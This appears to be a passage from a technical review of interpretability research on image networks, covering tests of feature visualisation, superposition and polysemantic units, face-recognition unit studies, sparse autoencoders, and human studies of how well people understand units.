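An optimised picture could produce an extreme response and still reflect how the network handles photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether it does in an unmodified GoogLeNet, using output units because each has a known class. Two photographs of cats tend to activate some of the same hidden units, since both show paws and fur. If the optimised picture for a "cat" unit reflects how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of those hidden units too.

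The researchers chose ten classes at random and made ten pictures of each, using the 2017 method with random transformations and wave patterns. They ran these pictures and ImageNet photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassified. In each layer, they compared the activity produced by three kinds of pairs:

1. Two photographs of the same class.
2. Two photographs of different classes.
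3. A photograph and an optimised picture of the same class.

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. If no two values are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values in the layer and d is the difference between a value's rank for one image and its rank for the other. Suppose a layer has five values, which rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one cat and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for another. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. GoogLeNet's largest layer has 802,816 values, and comparing every possible pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used a sample of the pairs.

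They then rescaled the results for each layer:

similarity = (ρ_picture − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

The similarity is 1 if the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than unrelated photographs do. If the average correlation were 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes and 0.34 between pictures and photographs, the similarity would be (0.34 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2.

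The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a picture of a cat and a photograph of a cat produced activity about as similar as photographs of a cat and a pizza would. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but argue that it should match them in the layers that respond to parts of objects. Two other measures, cosine similarity and ordinary correlation, led to the same conclusion.

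The search maximises only the response of a class unit, so it need not reproduce the hidden activity that ordinary images cause. That unit adds up many inputs, and different combinations can give the same sum. Ten hidden units that each contribute 1 have the same effect as two that each contribute 5, even if photographs never activate those two so strongly.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unusual image would fail the test by repeating the comparison with photographs from two other datasets. One contained newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes, and the other contained only things outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets were still much more alike than the optimised pictures and the ImageNet photographs were to each other. An ordinary change of subject or source is therefore not enough to explain the result.

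The test has two weaknesses. It compares values position by position, so a picture that repeats a cat's eye all over the frame could score badly even if it activates the right channels. Rescaling also magnifies small differences in early layers, where photographs of different classes may produce activity nearly as similar as photographs of the same class do. The researchers dropped layers where the two correlations differed by less than 0.01, but rescaling would still have stretched a difference of 0.02 to fill the whole scale.

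Passing the test wouldn't prove that a picture is a good explanation either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow has nothing to do with the unit's response.

### What the maximum and minimum leave open

Better regularisers might produce pictures that pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether finding a unit's true peak would be enough to understand the unit. Let f(x) be the unit's response to an image x, with all pixel values and responses between 0 and 1. Suppose we know the image x_max that produces the strongest response, f_max, and the image x_min that produces the weakest, f_min. We want to predict f(x) for a new image x.

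We can always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no other way of turning these four pieces of information into predictions can guarantee a smaller error. Let D be any such prediction rule. For every function f, there is another function f′ with the same maximum and minimum, at the same two images, for which

|f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2 for at least one image x

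A second theorem shows that the four pieces of information don't guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof uses pairs of very simple functions. Let the "image" be a single number x between 0 and 1, with a response of 0 at x_min = 0.2 and a response of 1 at x_max = 0.8. Both of these functions fit:

f₁(x) = [ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.8)] / 0.3

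f₂(x) = [ReLU(x − 0.2) − ReLU(x − 0.5)] / 0.3

| x | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, one function is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. Guessing a value of 0.5 there is wrong by 0.5 in both cases, and any other guess is further off for one of them. Two ReLU units are enough to compute either function, so a network could contain either one. The first is like a unit that responds only to close matches with its picture, and the second is like one that also responds to partial matches. For example, a detector for dogs' heads and a detector for the heads of furry animals in general might have the same best image.

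### When the peak is enough

We can reliably predict a unit's response to ordinary images from its feature visualisation only if we already know a great deal about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues worked out which kinds of knowledge are enough to guarantee reliable predictions.

| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its response, at least approximately? | Can we tell whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
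|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is part of a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| Its response changes no faster than a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
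| It always gives the same response | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are of little practical use because two points determine a straight line, and a function whose maximum equals its minimum is constant, so there is nothing to predict.

A limit on how fast the response can change would be more informative. Both functions in the example rise by about 3.3 for each unit of x, so we could rule them out if we knew that the response never changed by more than 2 per unit. Since the response is 0 at x = 0.2, it could then be at most 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 at x = 0.35, so it would have to be closer to the minimum there. But adversarial examples show that ordinary image networks can react sharply to tiny changes, so they are unlikely to have a limit low enough to be useful.

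The row on weighted sums is compatible with the earlier result that activation maximisation recovers the weights of a linear unit exactly, because the two place different limits on the image. The theorem limits each pixel separately, so the search pushes pixels to pure black or white, and the picture shows at most which weights are positive and which are negative. For example, with two pixels, the responses x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both lowest when the first pixel is black and the second is white, and highest when the colours are swapped. But if both pixels are white, the first response is 1 and the second is 0. The earlier calculation limited the length of the whole image, which makes the picture reflect the relative sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could make predictions reliable for linear units in this way, but they don't offer a similar guarantee for units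 deep inside a network.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its pictures mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### How much does a worst case matter?

The theorem rules out any guarantee that a picture shows how a unit behaves, but it doesn't imply that pictures usually mislead. For any unit that a picture describes well, there is another possible unit with the same picture that behaves differently. We don't know whether training often produces such units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others, depending on the training data. The theorem is also consistent with some experiments in which people used pictures to predict responses better than chance.

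The theorem is also limited because it concerns the largest error over all possible images, most of which look like static. Two units could differ greatly on static but agree on every photograph, and that difference would hardly matter to someone who wants to know how a network recognises birds. A theorem that covered only natural images would be more useful, but natural images are hard to define mathematically.

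Geirhos and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether the theory applies to trained networks. If simpler functions are easier to understand from their peaks, pictures should work better for units that behave more like linear functions. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they started from highly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps of activation maximisation. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The relationship weakened over the full 512 steps, and a different measure of linearity showed no relationship, so the results support the theory only slightly.

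The layer-by-layer test wasn't a worst case, since it used real photographs and a normally trained network. But it covered only ten output units of one network and one way of making pictures. Pictures of hidden units might be more reliable, because the search has fewer layers in which to find an unusual route to a unit in the middle of the network, though it could still find one.

### Newer methods on the same test

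*Feature Accentuation* (2024) includes a version of the test for a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. The method searches for an image x that maximises

φ(τ(x)) − λ‖Φ(τ(x)) − Φ(τ(x₀))‖

averaged over random transformations τ. Here φ is the response of the chosen unit, x₀ is the photograph, and Φ is the list of responses in one layer, usually an early one. The second term is close to the one in feature inversion, so the method strengthens a feature while keeping much of the photograph's hidden activity. A penalty on pixel differences worked less well, because it allowed only faint patterns spread over the whole image.

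Conventional pictures again did poorly when the researchers used ordinary correlation. The researchers' own pictures resembled photographs of the class even more than those photographs resembled one another. This can happen because the method exaggerates what members of a class have in common, much as an average face can be closer to most faces than two real faces are to each other. The result depended on λ. When λ was zero, the pictures became less similar to photographs, and when it was very high, they stayed close in early layers but became less similar to the class in later ones.

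The method has a large advantage in this test because it starts from a photograph and penalises departures from it. But it can also add things the network did not detect in the original. When the researchers strengthened the "school bus" unit for a photograph of an iguana, bus features appeared in the image, even though the iguana had strongly suppressed that unit. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends combining the result with a map of which parts of the photograph originally contributed to the response, and acknowledges that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation.

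Researchers have mostly judged the methods of 2025 and 2026 in other ways. Görgün and colleagues checked whether a network assigns its own class pictures to the intended class. The 50-layer ResNet did so for 21% of the pictures made with the older method, 29% of those made with MACO and 99.9% of those made with their own method, VITAL. One MACO picture of a Maltese dog got a probability of 41% for "silky terrier" and 20% for "coral reef". Increasing the intended score evidently doesn't stop other scores from rising too. Fel and colleagues, who used a different network to classify the pictures, got much better results for MACO. The results also depend on the settings, since MACO's accuracy fell to 2% when Görgün and colleagues made the pictures at a higher resolution.

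In a two-dimensional map of the ResNet's last hidden layer, VITAL's pictures of each of five dog breeds fell in the middle of that breed's photographs, while the older method's pictures all fell at about the same point, far from any photograph. This is a weaker test than comparing every layer, and it favours VITAL, which searches for images that match the activity produced by photographs.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, changed the direction of each step in the search. For any image x, one can describe much of what a network does as multiplying x by a table of weights W(x), which itself depends on x. They follow the row of this table for the chosen class, and soften the all-or-nothing decisions in ReLU and pooling. Starting from a photograph, they produce recognisable parts of the class, such as an ostrich's neck and beak, in five to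 ten steps.

One of their measures, infidelity, is lower when an explanation better predicts how a network's output changes after someone alters the photograph. The new direction reduced average infidelity by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5 compared with following the gradient, across two convolutional networks and a transformer. Unlike the peak alone, this result is evidence about how the networks behave near ordinary photographs. But Satkiewicz and colleagues studied only output classes and left hidden units to future work.

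### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised pictures to explore what a unit might do, but not to confirm it. A picture can suggest that a unit detects dogs' heads, but researchers need further evidence to tell whether it does.

An essay from the Explainable Intelligent Systems project, also titled *Feature Visualization* like the 2017 article, gives another reason for this distinction. Researchers adjust their methods until the pictures look meaningful to them, and discard settings that produce static, so they can't use meaningful-looking pictures as evidence that the units are easy to understand. The essay compares this to a psychologist who keeps changing the rules for excluding participants until a result becomes statistically significant. Such exploration is legitimate, and often necessary when nobody has a clear hypothesis yet, but a fair test requires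 choosing the procedure in advance.

Many researchers combine optimised pictures with the images that most activate a unit. The latter pass the layer-by-layer test because they are photographs. But they too show only the top of the unit's activation range, and two functions can have the same five or ten highest peaks but differ elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues add that if researchers select images above an activation threshold, many may barely exceed it, so a small change in the threshold can make the feature appear to mean something else.

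Interventions provide evidence that doesn't depend on whether an optimised picture looks convincing. Olah and colleagues, for example, set the weights of curve detectors by hand, and Yosinski and colleagues moved a face in front of a webcam.

Oikarinen and Weng's method tests a description over a unit's whole range. They describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts and use it to predict the response to new photographs:

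predicted response = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

Here P(c|x) is the probability, according to a model that compares images with text, that photograph x contains concept c. For the snow channel, the largest weights were 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". The researchers fitted the weights on 70% of the photographs and kept 20% for the final test. In one version of this test, they replaced the channel's real activity with its predicted activity and measured how well the network still worked. The weighted sums scored more than three times as high as earlier descriptions, most of which covered only the unit's strongest responses.

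## Does one unit stand for one thing?

The ResNet channel that responds most strongly to snow, and more weakly to dog-like animals, has no obvious one-word description. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks. It is hard to count a network's features by looking at pictures of its units, because one unit can respond to several features and one feature can affect many units.

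### How a unit comes to respond to several things

The directions a network uses for its features may not line up with its units. In the earlier example of the canary and the salmon, rotating the hidden layer could turn units with clear meanings into mixed ones without changing the output. The features' directions were still at right angles to each other, so rotating the layer back would restore the clear units.

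Superposition has the same effect for a different reason. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and no rotation can give every feature its own unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines superposition as the case where feature directions overlap but a single procedure can still read each feature's strength from the layer to within a chosen error. Finding polysemantic units is therefore not enough to show superposition, as noted in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally.

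ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' axes different from all other directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that this encourages features to align with units, while superposition discourages this alignment.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and has to store three features: eyes, wheels and leaves. One solution, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* uses as an example, is to place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

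eye = (1, 0), wheel = (−0.5, 0.87), leaf = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5, so their overlap is 0.5. By the formula given earlier, this is the smallest possible maximum overlap for three features in two dimensions.

The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. To read a feature back, one multiplies the activity by that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

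| What the picture contains | Layer's activity | Eye, wheel, leaf before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eye | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| An eye and a wheel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| An eye and a faint wheel of strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the picture contains only an eye, ReLU removes the interference and the eye is recovered exactly. When an eye and a wheel appear together, each comes out at half its strength, though a faint wheel disappears. A picture with all three gives the next layer the same input as an empty one.

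How well this works depends on how often the features occur together. If each appears independently in 5% of pictures, two or more appear together in only about 0.7%. The overlapping directions then give an average squared error, summed over the three features, of about 0.004. A layer that gave eyes and wheels a unit each and always treated leaves as absent would have an error of 0.05. But if each feature appears in half of all pictures, the overlapping directions give an error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the layer that treats leaves as absent.

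Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find arrangements like this. Like the model in Liu and colleagues' later study, their small networks tried to reconstruct a list of feature strengths x from fewer hidden units:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of biases, and the loss is the squared error weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two hidden units, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had hidden units.

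Features in photographs are probably rare enough for this to matter, since most positions in a picture contain no curve or dog's head. In a version of the experiment with equally important features, doubling the number of hidden units doubled the number of features learned. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit. If so, a feature with its own unit in a large network may already exist as an overlapping direction in a smaller one, so a new unit would not prove that the large network had learned anything new. They also say it is very unclear how far results from such small models apply to real networks.

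### Why an "eye" unit may not detect eyes

In the example above, the first unit happens to line up with the eye direction. If we rotate all three directions by 50 degrees, the overlaps between them stay the same, but the units respond differently.

| | Eye | Wheel | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.64 | −0.98 | 0.34 |
| Second unit | 0.77 | 0.17 | −0.94 |

If eyes and leaves are about equally strong and seldom appear together, the first unit's top-activating photographs will show eyes. An optimised picture might combine an eye with some leaf-like texture, which a viewer could attribute to the optimisation method. But a leaf of strength 2 produces a response of 0.68, more than an ordinary eye does. An eye next to a wheel gives 0.64 − 0.98 = −0.34, which ReLU would set to zero. As an eye detector, the unit would therefore give false positives and miss some real eyes.

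The layer still separates the three features as well as before. Adding 0.64 times the first unit's response to 0.77 times the second's recovers the eye feature, with the same interference as in the unrotated layer. This works only if the next layer receives both responses before ReLU removes the negative ones. In this example the eye detector is a direction that combines both units, and neither unit's picture shows it alone.

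### Identity, gender and viewpoint in the same units

Face recognisers are a good place to test this because researchers can label who is in each photograph and how far the head is turned. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, studied a 101-layer ResNet trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people. Its templates have 512 numbers, one from each unit in the top layer. They ran 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people through the network and calculated, for each unit,

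r² = (variation between the groups' averages) / (total variation)

where the groups are people, genders or ranges of viewpoint. A unit that gave the same response to every photograph of a person, but different responses to different people, would score 1 for identity.

| Property | Units with a significant difference | Average r² | Largest r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 0.691 | 0.761 |
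| Gender | 71.5% | 0.0045 | 0.041 |
| Viewpoint | 54.7% | 0.0020 | 0.018 |

The identity scores are partly due to chance. With only about six photographs per person, averages differ by chance, so even a unit with random responses would score about 0.16. Every unit still separated people much better than chance. The units also responded differently from one another, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.17 for 95% of pairs.

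This explains why a few units are enough to recognise people. Parde and colleagues picked units at random and measured how often, judged by those units alone, two photographs of the same person were more alike than two photographs of different people. Guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.72 with two units, 0.80 with four and almost 1 with all 512. An earlier version of the study, *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020), reports 0.95 with 16 units. The network makes this very fine distinction without a unit for any particular person.

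A linear classifier using all 512 units could tell a person's gender 91.1% of the time, and a linear formula using the same units could predict the angle of the head to within about 7 degrees. But viewpoint accounts for only 0.2% of a typical unit's variation. If the units were uncorrelated, these shares would add up, so 32 units would account for about 6% of the variation in viewpoint and 250 for half. This roughly fits the results, since predictions from 32 units were no better than chance and accurate predictions needed nearly half of the units.

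Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for directions with clearer meanings. It finds the direction along which the templates vary most, then the one at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first 150 or so directions aligned mainly with identity, those from about 150 to 200 with gender, and the later ones with viewpoint, although a few of the first ten also separated men from women. Each unit's axis was about equally similar to directions of all three kinds, and the same was true in a second network with a different design.

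This is strong evidence that single units in the top layer mix several properties, but it is not evidence of superposition. The three properties mostly occupy separate directions, so a rotation could account for the mixing. Principal component analysis also couldn't have revealed overlapping directions, because it always produces directions at right angles. Units in the top layer may be harder to interpret than those in hidden layers with ReLU. Rotating all the templates together doesn't change the cosine between any two of them, so training puts little pressure on the top layer's units to align with anything meaningful.

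Viewpoint is easy to recover from the layer as a whole, but someone who looked only at each unit's strongest responses would think that every unit prefers certain people and none responds to viewpoint. Parde and colleagues warn that pictures of high-level units may be misleading, partly because these units no longer correspond to particular places in the image.

### Units tuned to one person or to several

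Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, looked for units with preferred people throughout VGG-Face, the network whose late layers had produced pictures of differently shaped eyes and noses. They used 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and sorted the units in two steps:

1. A unit counts as identity-selective if its average response differs significantly between people (P < 0.01).
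2. If one person's average is at least two standard deviations above the mean for all 50, the unit is tuned to that person. A unit with one such person is a single-identity unit, and a unit with several is a multiple-identity unit.

In VGG-Face, identity-selective units appeared in every layer. They were common in early layers and again near the output. The early ones probably arise because simple properties such as contrast, wrinkles and colourful make-up differ between people. Later layers had a higher ratio of multiple-identity to single-identity units, and each multiple-identity unit was tuned to more people. Going deeper in the network therefore does not lead steadily towards one unit per person.

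However, a unit may be labelled "single-identity" only because it was tested on few people. If a unit's averages for 50 people followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them, or 1.1 people, would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Roughly a third of such units would have nobody above that threshold, a little over a third would have one person, and the rest would have two or more. With 5,000 people, a typical unit would have more than 100 above the threshold.

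A unit tuned to several people isn't necessarily polysemantic either, because it may respond to one feature that their faces share. Wang and colleagues placed the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with those that produced similar responses in the network close together. In the first fully connected layer, 24.9% of multiple-identity units were tuned to people who were close together on the map. In the second, 36.5% were. The remaining units are better candidates for polysemanticity, although a two-dimensional map can separate faces that are close together in the full layer.

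Wang and colleagues then removed units from the convolutional layers by setting their responses to zero, without retraining the network. They tested each layer by training a classifier to recognise the 50 people from that layer's responses.

| Units removed | Effect on recognition |
|---|---|
| A random 10% | Small drop, mainly in later layers |
| All single-identity units | About the same as removing a random 10% |
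| All multiple-identity units | Close to the intact network |
| Both kinds | About the same as removing a random 30% |
| A random 70% to 90% | The network no longer recognised people |

Neither kind is essential, and each can largely make up for the loss of the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that single-identity units matter somewhat more. But they removed all the units of each kind without accounting for how many there were, so the comparison doesn't show how much one unit of either kind contributes.

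The units left after removing both kinds included identity-selective ones with no person above the threshold. Units that were not identity-selective couldn't distinguish people by themselves, so much of the remaining performance probably came from these identity-selective units. A collection of pictures of each unit's preferred person would leave them out, even though they help the network recognise people. This agrees with what Parde and colleagues found in a different network.

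### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions rather than units, researchers need a way to find the directions. Principal component analysis can find at most as many as there are units, so it can't undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder can find more, because it assumes that only a few features are active at once. The version in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* works as follows:

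1. Run many images through the network and record one layer's activity for each patch as a list of numbers x.
2. Subtract a constant list b and multiply by a table of weights W₁. This gives one score for every feature in the dictionary, which is usually much longer than x.
3. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. The result is the list of feature activities, z.
4. Multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction, a column of a second table W₂, and add up the results together with b. This gives the reconstruction x̂.
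5. Adjust W₁, W₂ and b by gradient descent to make the reconstruction more accurate.

In symbols, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ = W₂z + b and z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

Another common version replaces the fixed k with a penalty λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) added to the loss, so training favours using few features. Both versions leave the original network unchanged. Researchers work out what each feature means only after training, from the images on which it is active.

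*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports on autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variation in each layer unexplained. People found the features easier to interpret than single units. The paper also tested whether a small set of features accounts for the network's answers better than an equally small set of units does. If m is the score for the correct class, relative to the average over all classes, then

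faithfulness = [m(selected features only) − m(nothing)] / [m(everything) − m(nothing)]

A faithfulness of 100% means that the selected features alone reproduce the score. The table gives averages over sets of different sizes for the three transformers described earlier.

| Transformer | Selected units | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 61.4% | 94.1% | 30.2% |
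| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% | 27.0% |

This is good evidence that these directions break down the network's computation better than its units do. The comparison favours features somewhat, because a long dictionary has more candidates than a layer has units. The researchers also edited hand-picked features to correct ImageNet classifiers that relied on misleading cues.

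Todorov and colleagues used the method on face templates. The DINOv3 features that Zhou and colleagues pictured came from a transcoder, a variant that learns to reproduce what one part of the network computes from its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that these methods can find meaningful directions even where there is no superposition, so finding such directions does not prove that superposition exists.

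### A larger dictionary finds narrower features

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a network's responses to yellow bills and orange bills are two vectors of length 1, 40 degrees apart. If the dictionary has room for only one direction to cover both and k is 1, the best direction lies halfway between them, 20 degrees from each. The reconstruction then misses sin²(20°), or about 12%, of each response's squared length. Researchers who looked at the images would call this direction a "bill" feature.

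If the autoencoder has room for two directions, it can use one for yellow bills and one for orange bills, and the error falls to zero. This is called feature splitting. The network hasn't changed, but it now appears to have finer features.

The two directions could instead represent bills in general and the difference between yellow and orange. Each bill would then need both features, with strengths of cos(20°) = 0.94 and sin(20°) = 0.34. This isn't possible if k is 1. With the penalty version, the strengths add up to 1.28 instead of 1, so training still favours separate features for yellow and orange bills. The pressure to use few features therefore encourages splitting even when a general feature plus a colour feature would describe the network just as well.

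A dictionary can't separate yellow bills from orange ones if both produce identical activity in the layer. But a layer's activity may vary in ways that don't affect the rest of the network, and a large enough dictionary can split features by those differences too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that an autoencoder can do well on standard tests while splitting one of the network's features into several.

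This makes it hard to use sparse autoencoders to test whether larger networks have finer features. If researchers use a dictionary of 8,000 features for a small network and one of 32,000 for a large network, the large network may seem to have finer features only because its dictionary is larger. Using the same dictionary size for both avoids this problem, but the autoencoder may then leave more of the larger network's activity unexplained. It would be fairer to try several dictionary sizes on both networks and check whether the larger network has finer features at every size.

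### Criticisms of the dictionaries

In the bill example, two different pairs of directions reconstruct the activity perfectly, so accurate reconstruction is not enough to identify the features a network uses. Two training runs with different random starting weights can produce different dictionaries, so a count or list of features from a single run may partly reflect chance.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025, the archetypal sparse autoencoder. It requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of activity that the network has actually produced:

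d = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, where no weight a is negative and the weights add up to 1

In the bill example, this rules out the direction for the difference between yellow and orange, because an average of the responses always lies between them and that direction is at right angles to their midpoint. Fel and colleagues reported that dictionaries became much more stable, and that a version allowing small departures from the averages reconstructed activity about as well as other methods. Stability makes features repeatable, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. The restriction could even exclude a direction the network does use, such as one for colour differences.

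A more basic criticism is that common tests may not measure whether an autoencoder has learned anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work from 2026 in which Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions close to their random starting values. On several tests, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. High scores and convincing feature descriptions therefore need to be compared with those from a random dictionary. The faithfulness test above used a different control, comparing selected features with random ones from the same trained dictionary.

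Sparse autoencoders can also have features that are active on almost every image. In Todorov and colleagues' autoencoders, the average feature was active on 0.4% of photographs. But the limit of about 32 active features per photograph doesn't restrict how many photographs a feature can be active on, so some features could be active on all of them. Such a feature is hard to interpret from the images that activate it most, because they show only the extremes of something that is always present.

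Some of these features may still be useful. In the early layers of vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found features that each respond to a particular row, column or patch position and together cover the whole image. A feature for the top row could be active in every photograph, whatever it shows. Its top-activating patches might have nothing in common except their position, so a viewer who looked for a shared object would misread the feature.

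Finally, the autoencoder leaves part of the activity unexplained, and as with Todorov and colleagues' face templates, this remainder may include features that support fine distinctions. But some of it may come from the simple way the autoencoder reads features. In the example with eyes, wheels and leaves, a picture with an eye and a wheel gave each of those two features a score of 0.5 instead of 1. Even with exactly the right three directions, an autoencoder using these scores would reconstruct the activity at half its length, leaving a quarter of its squared length unexplained. A slower method could search for the fewest features that add up to the activity without negative strengths. It would find an eye and a wheel at full strength and leave no remainder.

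## Can people understand the features, and does scale help?

A sparse autoencoder can find a direction that reconstructs a layer's activity well but means nothing to a person. To find out whether people understand a feature, researchers show them pictures of it and ask them to predict how the network will respond to something new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as the gain in accuracy:

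utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term matters because people can sometimes guess well with no explanation at all.

### Optimised pictures against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of this kind on hidden units. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it least. They had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, activated it strongly. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or optimised pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

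Ten people who knew convolutional networks worked through 45 channels. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with optimised pictures, and about half the time with no reference images. Optimised pictures helped, but photographs helped more. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

A second experiment tested 23 people on 80 other channels. The 13 novices did about as well as the 10 experts, and photographs led by a wider margin than in the first experiment, 91% to 72%. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, photographs still led by 73% to 64%. Channels hand-picked for their clear pictures were slightly easier than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

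Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how units behave on natural images. That seems right, but the test images came from the extremes of each channel's range, and most of a unit's effect lies between them. The researchers describe their results as an upper limit on how much the pictures help.

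### Predicting what happens when part of an image is hidden

Optimised pictures might be better than photographs for showing which part of an image causes a response. Photographs of dogs show eyes and faces together, whereas an optimised picture might isolate the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a 90×90-pixel square in each, placed where it reduced the response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

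The study involved 323 people online, and the researchers collected usable answers from 50 people for each kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also did the task, to show what well-informed and motivated people could achieve.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
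| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's summary gives 68% for optimised pictures. By either figure, the pictures improved accuracy by only 7 or 8 percentage points, and the alternatives did about as well. Simple rules that ignore the channel also did fairly well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63%, as did choosing the copy in which the square covered the area with less contrast.

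This is good evidence against a large advantage for optimised pictures, but the task could have missed a small one. The square covers about 16% of a 224×224 image, so it often hides much more than an eye. Participants also tended to do better when the responses to the two copies differed more, which suggests that some pairs were too close to judge.

### Nine networks, from 6.8 to 89 million parameters

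A larger network might be easier to understand because it has more units and less need to store features as overlapping directions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the original task of choosing between two photographs. Their nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. To test the effect of data, they compared a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on about 1 million ImageNet pictures with CLIP versions trained on 400 million pictures.

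The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as reference images, people scored about 80% for every network. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and people scored lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Neither more parameters nor more training pictures made the networks easier to understand. Optimised pictures helped people less than photographs did for all seven networks tested. The researchers left out the transformers because they had no reliable way to make optimised pictures for them.

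The networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The researchers chose the number of units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so they could have missed smaller ones. But if size made units much easier to understand, some improvement would probably have appeared with a thirteenfold increase in parameters.

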